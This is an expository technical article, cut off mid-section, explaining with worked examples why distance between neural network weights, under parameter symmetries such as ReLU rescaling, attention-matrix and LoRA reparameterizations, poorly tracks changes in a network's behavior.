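# Why distance between neural network weights is a poor measure of behavioral change

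## What weight distance is and what it is asked to show

Weight distance measures how far apart two settings of a neural network's numerical parameters are. Engineers mostly compute it between a network before and after further training. They often treat it as a sign of how much the network's behavior changed, since the parameters determine everything the network does. That inference needs checking because different parameter settings can compute exactly the same function.

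### Networks, loss and training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Here $\theta$ denotes the full list of weights, and $f_\theta(x)$ denotes the output at an input $x$, which might be the pixels of an image or the tokens (word pieces) of a text. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to each resulting number. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A neuron is one weighted sum followed by one activation.

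A single neuron is enough to work with:

$$f(x) = v \cdot \max(0,\; u \cdot x)$$

The input is $x = (x_1, x_2)$, $u = (u_1, u_2)$ holds the neuron's incoming weights, $v$ is its outgoing weight, and $u \cdot x$ means $u_1x_1 + u_2x_2$. Our example uses $u = (2, 1)$ and $v = 2$, so $\theta_0 = (2, 1, 2)$. At the input $(1, 1)$, the weighted sum is 3, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the output is 6. At $(-1, 0)$, the sum is $-2$, the ReLU changes it to 0, and the output is 0. Language models have billions of weights and more complicated layers, but $\theta$ still determines $f_\theta$.

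Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss $L(\theta)$, a single number measuring how badly the outputs fit a set of targets. The basic training step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Suppose the target at $(1, 1)$ is 5 and the loss is half the squared error. The loss starts at 0.5 and its gradient is $(2, 2, 3)$. A step with $\eta = 0.01$ gives the weights $(1.98, 0.98, 1.97)$, an output of about 5.83 and a loss of about 0.35. A real training run takes many thousands of steps over many examples. Fine-tuning continues this process on new data, starting from the weights that an earlier, usually much larger run produced.

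### Four ways to measure the move

Suppose fine-tuning changes the one-neuron network's parameters from $\theta_0 = (2, 1, 2)$ to $\theta_1 = (2.1, 1.2, 1.8)$. The difference is $\Delta = (0.1, 0.2, -0.2)$. Several norms, or measures of a vector's length, can turn this difference into a single number.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$ | 0.3 |
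| Maximum distance | $\lVert\Delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i \lvert\Delta_i\rvert$ | 0.2 |
| Relative distance | $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \,/\, \lVert\theta_0\rVert_2$ | 0.3 / 3 = 10% |
| Mean per-weight relative change | average of $\lvert\Delta_i\rvert / \lvert\theta_{0,i}\rvert$ | (5% + 20% + 10%) / 3 ≈ 11.7% |

"Weight distance" without a qualifier means Euclidean distance. Relative weight distance exists because a raw distance is hard to interpret without knowing how large the weights were to begin with. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) fine-tuned Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions, and found that this moved the weights by 0.44 percent of their norm.

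The last measure in the table comes from *TopoTuner* (2026), which reports a mean per-weight change of 12.57 percent after fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on school mathematics problems. Comparing this 12.57 with the earlier 0.44 does not show that the second model moved almost thirty times as far, because the per-weight average counts a percentage change in a tiny weight as much as one in a large weight. If the weights are $(2, 0.01, 2)$ and only the middle one moves, by 0.02, the relative distance is about 0.7 percent and the mean per-weight change is about 67 percent. A report that a model "changed by a few percent" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

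### What counts as a change in behavior

Behavior here means outputs, or output probabilities, on inputs that matter. The move from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ changes the one-neuron network's output from 6 to 5.94 at the input $(1, 1)$, from 4 to 3.78 at $(1, 0)$, and from 2 to 2.16 at $(0, 1)$, but leaves it at 0 at $(-1, 0)$. Behavioral change therefore has no single value until someone chooses the inputs and a way of combining the differences. For a medical classifier, the inputs that matter might be next year's scans. For a chat model, they might include a rare kind of request where a wrong answer does real harm.

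Classifiers and language models usually output a probability for each option or possible next token, so comparing a model's behavior before and after an update means comparing two probability distributions. A standard measure is the KL divergence, $\sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, where $p$ holds the old probabilities and $q$ the new ones; the unit is the nat. If a model gave two options 90 and 10 percent before an update and 80 and 20 percent after it, the divergence is about 0.037 nats. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) uses a coarser measure, which compares the 25 tokens that the base model ranks highest with the 25 that the tuned model ranks highest. It divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists and subtracts the result from one. Two lists with 20 tokens in common would score one third. The coarsest measure is the share of decisions that change.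 In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the released Laya model and its fine-tuned version chose different answers on 26.7 percent of the test questions.

A network's behavior can change without changing its loss. If the target is 5, for example, outputs of 6 and 4 have the same squared error. Benchmark scores can also stay the same when behavior changes, because new mistakes can offset new correct answers. Two of the models that Khan and colleagues fine-tuned used the same recipe and data and differed only in the random seed. Both scored 92.6 percent on 743 English questions, and they scored 73.6 and 73.9 percent on 322 multilingual ones. Yet they gave different answers to 8.3 percent of the 1,065 questions, or nearly 90 of them. The questions are synthetic and a language model supplied the labels, so the accuracy figures deserve some caution, but the disagreement figure doesn't depend on the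 labels.

### Where weight distance stands in for behavior

Fitting new data can destroy what earlier training put in place, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and one remedy is to charge the network for moving. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, observed that fine-tuning drove some parameters of image classifiers far from their initial values, and they tied this to a loss of useful initial knowledge. Their penalty, L2-SP (the letters SP stand for "starting point"), adds a term to the loss:

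$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert w - w^0 \rVert_2^2$$

where $w^0$ is the pretrained weight vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull. Ordinary weight decay has the same form with zero in place of $w^0$, so it pulls the weights toward the origin and away from whatever the first training run found. Where the new task requires a new final layer, there is no old value to return to, and that layer gets ordinary weight decay.

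*Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) explains that such penalties keep the weights near the pretrained ones so that the tuned model does not differ too much from the initial model. But it questions whether closeness is why L2-SP works. On a dataset of dog breeds, the distance from the starting weights grew much larger within a few iterations and then levelled off, even under the penalty. This doubt concerns why the method helps on the new task, and leaves open whether a small distance, when it does occur, means a small change in behavior.

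Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, refines the idea by charging more for some weights than for others. In the notation of Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, its penalty for learning a task B after a task A is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{i,A})^2$$

where $\theta_{i,A}$ is the value of weight $i$ after task A, and $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the network's output probabilities on task A are to that weight. This is still a distance between weights, but one whose units come partly from outputs.

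Both kinds of penalty remain in use. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) penalizes distance from the pretrained weights for a slightly different reason, to keep the tuned model close to a linear approximation of itself that is easier to analyze. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020) tried the penalty in two norms and found that results on new tasks differed between them. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) still uses L2-SP as a comparison method, but leaves some parameters out of the penalty. According to the paper, this means a neuron that starts near zero can turn in almost any direction with little penalty, and its outgoing weight can then scale it up into a new feature. In *RAFT* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues object that L2-SP and EWC constrain parameters while ignoring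 functional behavior. Their method for language models penalizes the KL divergence between output distributions.

A penalty can always lose out to a strong enough gain on the new task, so some methods set a budget for the distance instead. Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, train image models on a long series of tasks and try to hold the weights within a distance $\tau$ of where the previous task left them:

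$$\lVert \theta - \theta^\star_t \rVert \le \tau$$

The optimizer strengthens the pull toward $\theta^\star_t$ when the distance exceeds the budget and weakens it once the weights are back within the budget. On a stream of 100 tasks, a standard optimizer ended with an average accuracy of 0.66 percent, and the budgeted one with 73.12 percent. Both trained only small matrices added to a frozen network, so the budget covers those matrices, not the whole model. The paper calls $\tau$ a "safety radius". To connect this radius to predictions, it assumes that within the radius every class score changes by at most a fixed constant times the distance moved.

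Other papers use the distance only as a description. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) computes the norm of the weight change in each of 435 components of a language model. It finds the largest shifts in the matrices that read tokens in and write them out, and interprets these as the model re-anchoring its vocabulary toward Tibetan. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026) tracks the distance from pretrained weights during fine-tuning and reports a smaller move when the pretraining dataset resembles the new one. It also compares the networks' internal features as further evidence. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) instead uses the distance to explain how detectable a change in outputs is. It studies how an outside user could notice that a provider has altered a model, using the token probabilities that the model returns. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small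 added matrices and freezes the rest, was much harder to detect than full fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to weight distance. After 16 steps, a small Qwen model had moved $9.5 \times 10^{-8}$ under LoRA and $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ under full fine-tuning.

The stakes are highest when a model keeps learning after its safety tests. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. Models in medicine, driving and finance need regular updates, but each update can break something, and repeating the full evaluation every time may cost too much, take too long or require data that is no longer available. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration has outlined a route for pre-planned updates, provided the developer can show in advance that they are safe. Their proposal gives each weight an interval around its tested value and clips any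 update that goes outside these intervals back into them. If all the intervals had the same half-width $r$, this rule would limit the maximum distance to $r$.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same construction to reinforcement learning, where training follows a reward signal, and tests it in small grid worlds with known hazards. It rejects EWC for this purpose because EWC's penalty only encourages closeness, and a strong reward can override it. Both proposals that use this construction compute bounds on the network's outputs over the whole box and widen the intervals only as far as those bounds allow, so they don't assume that a small move is safe. The budget in *STABLE* depends on the assumed constant instead of such a calculation.

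Much of this practice assumes that if the weights moved little, the behavior changed little. Benjamin and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that methods that act on parameters are useful to the extent that distance between parameters tracks distance between functions, and that people had relied on this correspondence without testing it.

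## Weight changes that leave the network's function untouched

Benjamin and colleagues' doubt has a basis in simple algebra. The weights of some networks can move a long way without changing a single output, and ReLU networks are the easiest place to see this. For any positive number $a$,

$$\max(0,\, a z) = a \max(0,\, z)$$

For any positive factor $a$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(az) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, because both sides equal $az$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The equation can fail if $a$ is negative. For example, with $a = -1$ and $z = 3$, the left side is 0 and the right side is $-3$.

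### Rescaling a ReLU network

Consider a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$. The matrix $W_1$ holds the incoming weights of the hidden neurons and $W_2$ holds their outgoing weights. Multiply all of $W_1$ by $a$ and divide all of $W_2$ by $a$. The factor passes through the ReLU and cancels:

$$\tfrac{1}{a} W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a W_1 x) = \tfrac{1}{a} W_2 \cdot a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

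Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) based their criticism of flatness measures on this transformation in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They note that it also works for convolutional layers and for some relatives of the ReLU, such as the leaky ReLU. If a neuron has a bias (a constant added to its weighted sum), the bias is scaled by the same factor as the incoming weights.

The neurons in a layer don't need to share a factor. In a network $f(x) = \sum_i v_i \max(0, u_i \cdot x)$, each neuron $i$ can have its own positive $a_i$:

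$$(u_i,\, v_i) \;\to\; (a_i u_i,\; v_i / a_i)$$

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor $a$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $a$ leaves the network's function unchanged. This is called the rescaling symmetry. Each neuron's factor can be chosen independently, so a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 independent directions in which its weights can change without affecting the function. In a deeper network, a weight between two hidden layers is multiplied by the factor of the neuron it enters and divided by the factor of the neuron it leaves. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) states the rule for any activation with $\sigma(az) = a^p \sigma(z)$, where the outgoing weights are divided by $a^p$, or $a^2$ for a squared ReLU.

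With a single number $x$ as input, the one-neuron network computes $f(x) = v \max(0, ux)$. When $(u, v) = (1, 1)$, this is $\max(0, x)$. Multiplying $u$ by 100 and dividing $v$ by 100 gives $(100, 0.01)$. At $x = 3$, the first network outputs 3, and the second outputs $0.01 \times 300 = 3$. At $x = -2$, both output 0. Every pair with positive $u$ and $uv = 1$ computes this same function. The Euclidean distance between the two weight settings is about 99, whereas the fine-tuning step in the previous section had a length of 0.3 and changed the output at three of the four inputs.

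### Reordering neurons, and some degenerate cases

The order of the neurons within a layer has no effect on the sum that they feed into. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, then

$$(W_1,\, W_2) \;\to\; (P W_1,\; W_2 P^{-1})$$

leaves the function alone. This works for any activation that treats all neurons in the layer alike. Ten neurons already have 3,628,800 orderings. Unlike a rescaling, a permutation can't be made gradually, because the weights jump from one ordering to the next.

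Networks with other activations have other symmetries. The tanh function satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so flipping the sign of both the incoming and outgoing weights of a tanh neuron leaves the network's function unchanged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reports that, under known conditions, permutations and sign flips explain every case in which two tanh networks compute the same function.

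In ReLU networks, different weights can compute the same function even when no rescaling or permutation turns one set into the other. For example, the neuron $\max(0, ax + b)$ outputs zero everywhere when $(a, b)$ is either $(0, 0)$ or $(0, -1)$. Dong and Cheng list further cases. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so outgoing weights of 3 and 5 are equivalent to 1,000 and $-992$. Zhao and colleagues cite a result that two-layer ReLU networks have no equivalences beyond rescaling and permutation if one excludes pairs of neurons that switch on and off along the same boundary.

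Zhao and colleagues also describe looser symmetries, which preserve only the loss or only the outputs on a particular batch of data. With these, behavior can still change on other inputs, so "symmetry" here means a weight change that preserves the output on every input.

### Normalization layers and output probabilities

Many networks normalize a neuron's weighted sum before passing it on. Batch normalization subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the sum over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation $s$. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by a positive $c$ multiplies the sum, the mean and the standard deviation by $c$ as well:

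$$\frac{cz - c\mu}{cs} = \frac{z - \mu}{s}$$

If a neuron's sums on three examples are 2, 4 and 6, batch normalization converts them to about $-1.22$, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by ten changes the sums to 20, 40 and 60 but leaves the normalized values the same. The overall size of these weights therefore doesn't affect the network's function, and no outgoing weight has to shrink to compensate. Layer normalization computes its statistics across the neurons of a layer, so the incoming weights of the whole layer have to be scaled by the same factor to leave the function unchanged. Standard implementations add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so in practice rescaling the weights changes the normalized values very slightly.

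Adding to a classifier's last-layer weights, rather than multiplying them, can leave its output unchanged. The softmax function turns scores $z_i$ into probabilities $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Scores of 2 and 0 give about 88 and 12 percent, and so do scores of 12 and 10, because adding the same number to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Each score $z_i$ is $w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is a row of the last weight matrix and $x$ is the input to that layer. Adding the same vector $g$ to every row therefore raises every score by $g \cdot x$ and doesn't change the probabilities.

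### Attention heads

Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, pass information between tokens through attention heads. A head computes a query $x_i W_Q$ for token $i$ and a key $x_j W_K$ for token $j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are row vectors that represent the tokens. The score between them is

$$\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. A softmax turns the scores into shares $p_{ij}$, and the head adds $\sum_j p_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ to token $i$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices.

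The query and key matrices affect the result only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$, and the value and output matrices only through $W_V W_O$. Any invertible matrices $G$ and $H$ of the right sizes can therefore go in between:

$$W_Q \to W_Q G, \quad W_K \to W_K G^{-\top}, \qquad W_V \to W_V H, \quad W_O \to H^{-1} W_O$$

The product of the new query and key matrices is $W_Q G G^{-1} W_K^\top$, where $G$ and $G^{-1}$ cancel. The simplest choice of $G$ multiplies a head's query weights by a number $c$ and divides its key weights by $c$. Kim (2026) studies this case in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. Whole heads can also be reordered, as neurons can.

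Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Llama and Qwen models use, narrows the choice of $G$. It rotates each query and key before the score is taken, two coordinates at a time, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair of coordinates turns at its own speed. The rotations for the two positions combine into a single rotation $\Omega$ that depends only on how far apart the tokens are, and it sits between the query and key matrices:

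$$x_i W_Q\, \Omega\, W_K^\top x_j^\top$$

Inserting $G$ and its inverse now gives $G\,\Omega\,G^{-1}$ in the middle, which equals $\Omega$ for every distance between tokens only if $G$ commutes with all these rotations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that $G$ can then rotate each pair of coordinates by some angle and stretch it by some factor, but can't mix pairs that turn at different speeds. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or $d_k$ in all, down from $d_k^2$. RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so $H$ stays unrestricted. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* shows that older sinusoidal encodings don't reduce the symmetry in this way.

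The smallest GPT-2 model has attention heads of size 64 and doesn't use rotary position encoding (RoPE). The table compares one of these heads with a head of the same size that uses RoPE.

| Free dimensions in one head of size 64 | Without RoPE | With RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Query–key | 64² = 4,096 | 64 |
| Value–output | 64² = 4,096 | 64² = 4,096 |
| Total | 8,192 | 4,160 |

The four matrices of the GPT-2 head hold $4 \times 768 \times 64 = 196{,}608$ weights, so one dimension in 24 has no effect on the function. Twelve layers with twelve heads each have 1,179,648 free dimensions. Wang and Wang (2026) similarly find over 1.1 million in a transformer with 110 million parameters, in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*. They also prove that standard attention has no further symmetries of this kind, provided that the matrices have full rank and the inputs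 can vary each head's attention pattern freely enough. Many recent models have fewer free dimensions per head, because groups of query heads share one set of keys and values. All the heads in a group must therefore use the same value–output matrix $H$ (*GaugeQuant*, 2026).

### Feed-forward layers, the residual stream and adapters

Between its attention blocks, a transformer has feed-forward layers, and in Llama-style models these don't use ReLU. They compute

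$$W_d\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot W_u x\right)$$

where SiLU is a smooth activation and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU lacks the scaling property of ReLU, so $W_g$ has to keep its scale. But $W_u$ enters linearly. Multiplying row $j$ of $W_u$ by $c$ and dividing column $j$ of $W_d$ by $c$ therefore changes nothing, and the hidden units can still be reordered.

Another symmetry spans the whole model. Each block reads from and adds to a running vector per token, called the residual stream. In many models, the block first applies RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length (up to a constant). A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after this step gives the same result, as long as nothing rescales individual coordinates in between. Let $U$ be a rotation matrix. Every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream changes to $U^\top W$, and every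 matrix that writes to it, including the token embeddings, changes to $WU$. The stream is then rotated throughout the model, but the matrices that read from it undo the rotation, so the model's output stays the same. *ARO* (2026) notes that most studies of transformer symmetries focus on queries and keys inside a single attention block. The rotation symmetry of the stream is much larger than those. For a stream of 4,096 numbers, it has $4{,}096 \times 4{,}095 / 2$, or about 8.4 million, free dimensions.

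The small matrices in a LoRA adapter have the same kind of freedom as attention heads. They come in pairs, and each pair changes a frozen weight matrix by its product $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is called the rank. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$,

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

A rank-8 adapter thus has up to 64 free dimensions for each matrix that it modifies. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, gives an example small enough to check by hand:

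$$\begin{bmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac14 \\ 1 & \tfrac12 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 8 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 8 \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $R$ multiplies the first column of $B$ by 2 and the second by 4, and $R^{-1}$ divides the corresponding rows of $A$ by the same numbers, so the product $BA$ added to the frozen matrix does not change.

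### Two points, or two descriptions of one point

All these transformations move a network from one point in its parameter space to another. Many papers, including Kim's, call them reparameterizations or changes of coordinates, which can be confusing because a symmetry is different from a change of coordinates. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes the two. A symmetry involves one parameter space and one loss function $L$, which takes the same value at two different points. A change of coordinates involves two parameter spaces with a one-to-one map $\varphi$ between them. It gives the point $\theta$ a new description, $\psi = \varphi(\theta)$, and the loss a new formula, $\hat{L}(\psi) = L(\varphi^{-1}(\psi))$.

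Weight normalization is a training technique that describes a weight vector by its length and direction. For example, the vector $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Describing the vector this way doesn't change the weights, while doubling the length to 10 gives $(6, 8)$, which generally changes the network's function. Weight normalization is therefore not a symmetry, though it does affect training, because a gradient step on the length and direction differs from a gradient step on the original weights. Common implementations do add a symmetry, because they store the direction as a vector of any length and divide by that length when they use it. Rescaling the stored vector therefore leaves the function unchanged.

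A change of coordinates can also distort distance. Moving from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, 3)$ covers a distance of about 1.41 in the original weights. If we instead describe the weights by length and direction, the length stays at 5 and the direction changes by only 0.28 radians. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies to a failure to convert the metric, a matrix $M$ that assigns a length to each small step. People usually leave the metric out because it is the identity matrix in ordinary coordinates. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the coordinate change $\varphi$, the metric must become $J^{-\top} M J^{-1}$ in the new coordinates for lengths to agree in both descriptions.

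They leave symmetries to future work, and the conversion can't fix the one-neuron example. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$ compute the same function, but they are different points, and a correctly converted metric keeps them the same distance apart in every coordinate system.

### Moving weights on purpose

Engineers use these symmetries when they compress models. Quantization stores weights and intermediate values with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. A few unusually large values make this difficult, because covering them with the small set of available numbers means spacing those numbers too far apart to represent the other values accurately. Rotation spreads a large value over many coordinates. For example, rotating $(10, 0)$ by 45 degrees gives about $(7.07, 7.07)$, which has the same length but a smaller maximum.

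Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, apply this to whole language models. In Llama models, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which would get in the way of a rotation. They first fold these scales into the weight matrices that follow. For the key matrix, the two steps together are

$$W_K \to U^\top \mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\, W_K$$

where $\alpha$ holds the scales. *DFRot* (2024) goes through a Llama model matrix by matrix: the query, key, value and first feed-forward matrices take $U^\top$ on the input side, the attention output and last feed-forward matrices take $U$ on the output side, and the final prediction matrix takes $U^\top$ again. Nearly every number in the model's weight matrices changes, and apart from rounding the outputs do not.

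Only the next step, rounding to 4 bits, noticeably worsens the model's performance. Ashkboos and colleagues report that Llama-2 70B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by at most 0.47, and that the model kept 99 percent of its accuracy on tasks without examples. Because of RoPE, they can't build an arbitrary rotation into the query and key weights, so they rotate the queries and keys while the model runs. *GaugeQuant* learns a separate rotation for each value–output pair. It doesn't use the rotations that RoPE allows between queries and keys, because there are too few of them to suppress the large values.

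Rescaling serves the same purpose. Kim cites one quantization method that evens out the ranges of weights in neighboring layers and another that moves scale from a layer's activations into the matching weights. Without such a step, trained models seem to stay fairly balanced. In eight public checkpoints, Kim could balance the paired attention matrices with factors between 0.837 and 1.077, far from the factor of 100 in the one-neuron example.

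Equivalent weights are also useful for file compression. Koike-Akino searches through them for a version that compresses better. On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, this saved 14,416 bytes from a compressed file of roughly 208 million bytes. The paper's headline savings of up to 23.4 percent, on a larger version of the model, come from edits that slightly change the outputs.

Two models that compute the same function can still respond differently to later changes. Multiplying the query weights by $c$ divides their gradient by $c$, and some pruning methods remove the heads with the smallest gradients. Kim applied such a method to an ELECTRA sentiment classifier and an equivalent rescaled version, removing 22 heads from each. The two selections differed in four heads. The original's accuracy dropped to 50.92 percent, close to guessing, while the rescaled version scored 94.84 percent.

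### How exact the equivalence is on a computer

The cancellations are exact for real numbers, but computers round. The number 0.01 has no exact binary form, so the networks $(1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$ can disagree in the last digit at some inputs. Rescaling by 128 instead of 100 would avoid this, because multiplying by a power of two changes only a floating-point number's exponent, unless the result is too large or too small for the format. Koike-Akino's strictest search limits the rescaling of feed-forward layers to powers of two. Even then, the order in which a processor adds a long sum can affect the rounding, so the search accepts a candidate only if its sampled outputs match the original's exactly. A general invertible matrix inside an attention head often fails this test once the new weights are stored in 16 bits. Ashkboos and colleagues claim unchanged output only "assuming sufficient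 precision".

In practice, function-preserving transformations change a network's outputs very little. Wang and Wang transformed GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found the outputs unchanged to machine precision, while transformations outside the symmetry group caused large errors. Kim compared predictions before and after rescaling and found that no classifier changed a label on the examples tested. In the language models, the most likely next token changed in only one test, on one layer of GPT-2-large. It changed at 0.0492 percent of positions (about 1 in 2,000).

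## Why weight norms and update distances depend on the choice of equivalent weights

Equivalent weights give the same outputs, so a measure of behavioral change should give the same result for any of them, but weight distance does not. A large change to the weights can leave the network's function unchanged, and two updates of the same length from equivalent starting points can change the function by very different amounts.

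### The same function from two starting points

The settings $(u, v) = (1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$ of $f(x) = v\max(0, ux)$ from the previous section are equivalent but lie about 99 apart.

Adding 0.1 to $v$ raises the output at $x = 1$ from 1 to 1.1 if the weights start at $(u, v) = (1, 1)$, but from 1 to 11 if they start at $(100, 0.01)$. The two steps have the same length and start from the same function, but the second changes the output a hundred times as much. Adding 0.1 to $u$ instead raises the second network's output only to 1.001.

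Dividing by the norm of the weights makes the comparison worse. Adding 0.1 to the second weight of $(1, 1)$ raises the output by a tenth, and the step is about 7 percent of the norm. Adding 0.1 to the second weight of $(100, 0.01)$ multiplies the output by eleven, but the step is only 0.1 percent of the norm. The update that changes the output more is therefore about seventy times smaller in relative distance.

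The norm is 1.41 for one setting and 100 for the other. Weights with a small norm can't produce a steep function, because $u^2 + v^2$ is never less than $2|uv|$. But we can't infer anything about the function from a large norm, since rescaling can give any network of this kind a norm as large as we like without changing its function.

A single gradient step can make two equivalent networks behave very differently. Dinh and colleagues show that multiplying the incoming weights by $a$ and dividing the outgoing ones by $a$ divides the incoming gradient by $a$ and multiplies the outgoing gradient by $a$. Suppose the target at $x = 1$ is 2, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.01. From $(1, 1)$, one step leads to $(1.01, 1.01)$ and raises the output from 1 to about 1.02. From $(100, 0.01)$, the gradient is $(-0.01, -100)$, so one step raises the outgoing weight $v$ to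 1.01 and the output from 1 to about 101.

### Normalized layers

For weights that feed into a normalization layer, only the direction of the weight vector matters, so the natural measure of an update is the angle it turns the vector. A step of length $s$, perpendicular to a vector of length $n$, turns it by $\arctan(s/n)$, which is close to $s/n$ radians when the step is short relative to the vector. For example, $(3, 4)$, $(30, 40)$ and $(0.3, 0.4)$ are equivalent, but a perpendicular step of length 0.5 turns the first by 5.7 degrees, the second by 0.57 degrees and the third by 45 degrees.

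Steps aren't always perpendicular. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, derive the exact angle for any step. Without weight decay, it satisfies

$$\tan(\Delta\phi) = \frac{s\sqrt{1 - c^2}}{n - sc}$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the vector that the optimizer subtracts from them. With $c = 0$, the formula reduces to $s/n$. With $c = -1$, the step points straight outward, so it lengthens the vector without turning it, and the whole weight distance is behaviorally empty.

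Researchers first encountered this problem when studying learning rates. A step of a given size turns a longer weight vector less, and the longer vector also has a smaller gradient. Under plain gradient descent these two effects multiply, so *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) gives the effective learning rate as $\eta / \lVert w \rVert^2$. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) notes that multiplying the initial weights by $C$ has the same effect as dividing their learning rate by $C^2$, and therefore suggests that researchers report the initialization as well as the learning rate. For Adam, an optimizer whose step length barely depends on the size of the gradient, the factor is $C$ rather than $C^2$, according to *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024).

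A reported weight distance is hard to interpret without the norm of the weights. Norms drift during training because a step perpendicular to the weight vector always lengthens it, by the Pythagorean theorem. In Xiao and colleagues' runs at a constant learning rate, one optimizer rotated the weights less and less per unit of update as their norm grew. A distance of 1 late in such a run therefore corresponds to a smaller rotation than a distance of 1 at the beginning.

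The angle between two weight vectors doesn't change when either is stretched, so it avoids the problem of scale. But it describes only one layer's weights, and a one-degree change may affect the network's behavior a great deal or not at all, depending on what the later layers do with that layer's output.

### Adapters

In a LoRA adapter, the norms of $B$ and $A$ can differ a lot from the norm of their product $BA$, the change that they make together. Koike-Akino's two equivalent adapters from the previous section illustrate this:

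| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of $B$ | 1.25 | 3.16 |
| Norm of $A$ | 10 | 3.16 |
| Norm of both together | 10.08 | 4.47 |
| Norm of the merged update $BA$ | 10 | 10 |

The two versions lie 7.35 apart but make exactly the same change to the model. However, adding 0.1 to the top-left entry of $B$ changes the merged update by 0.45 in the first version and by 0.22 in the second. With a more lopsided pair, the ratio between these two changes could be as large as in the one-neuron example.

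If $B$ and $A$ move by at most $s$ each, the merged update moves by at most

$$s\,(\lVert A \rVert + \lVert B \rVert) + s^2$$

A distance budget on adapter matrices, like the one in *STABLE*, limits the merged change only if the matrices' norms are also limited. Measuring the merged update $BA$ directly removes this dependence on the norms, because $BA$ is the same for every equivalent pair of $B$ and $A$. But the merged matrix is still one of the network's weight matrices, so any symmetry the network has there still applies to it. For example, query and key weights can change together without changing their product.

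### Joint and separate invariance

These examples involve two different requirements. Let $g$ and $h$ be symmetry transformations, and let $d$ be some distance between weight settings. Call $d$ jointly invariant if applying the same transformation to both networks never changes it:

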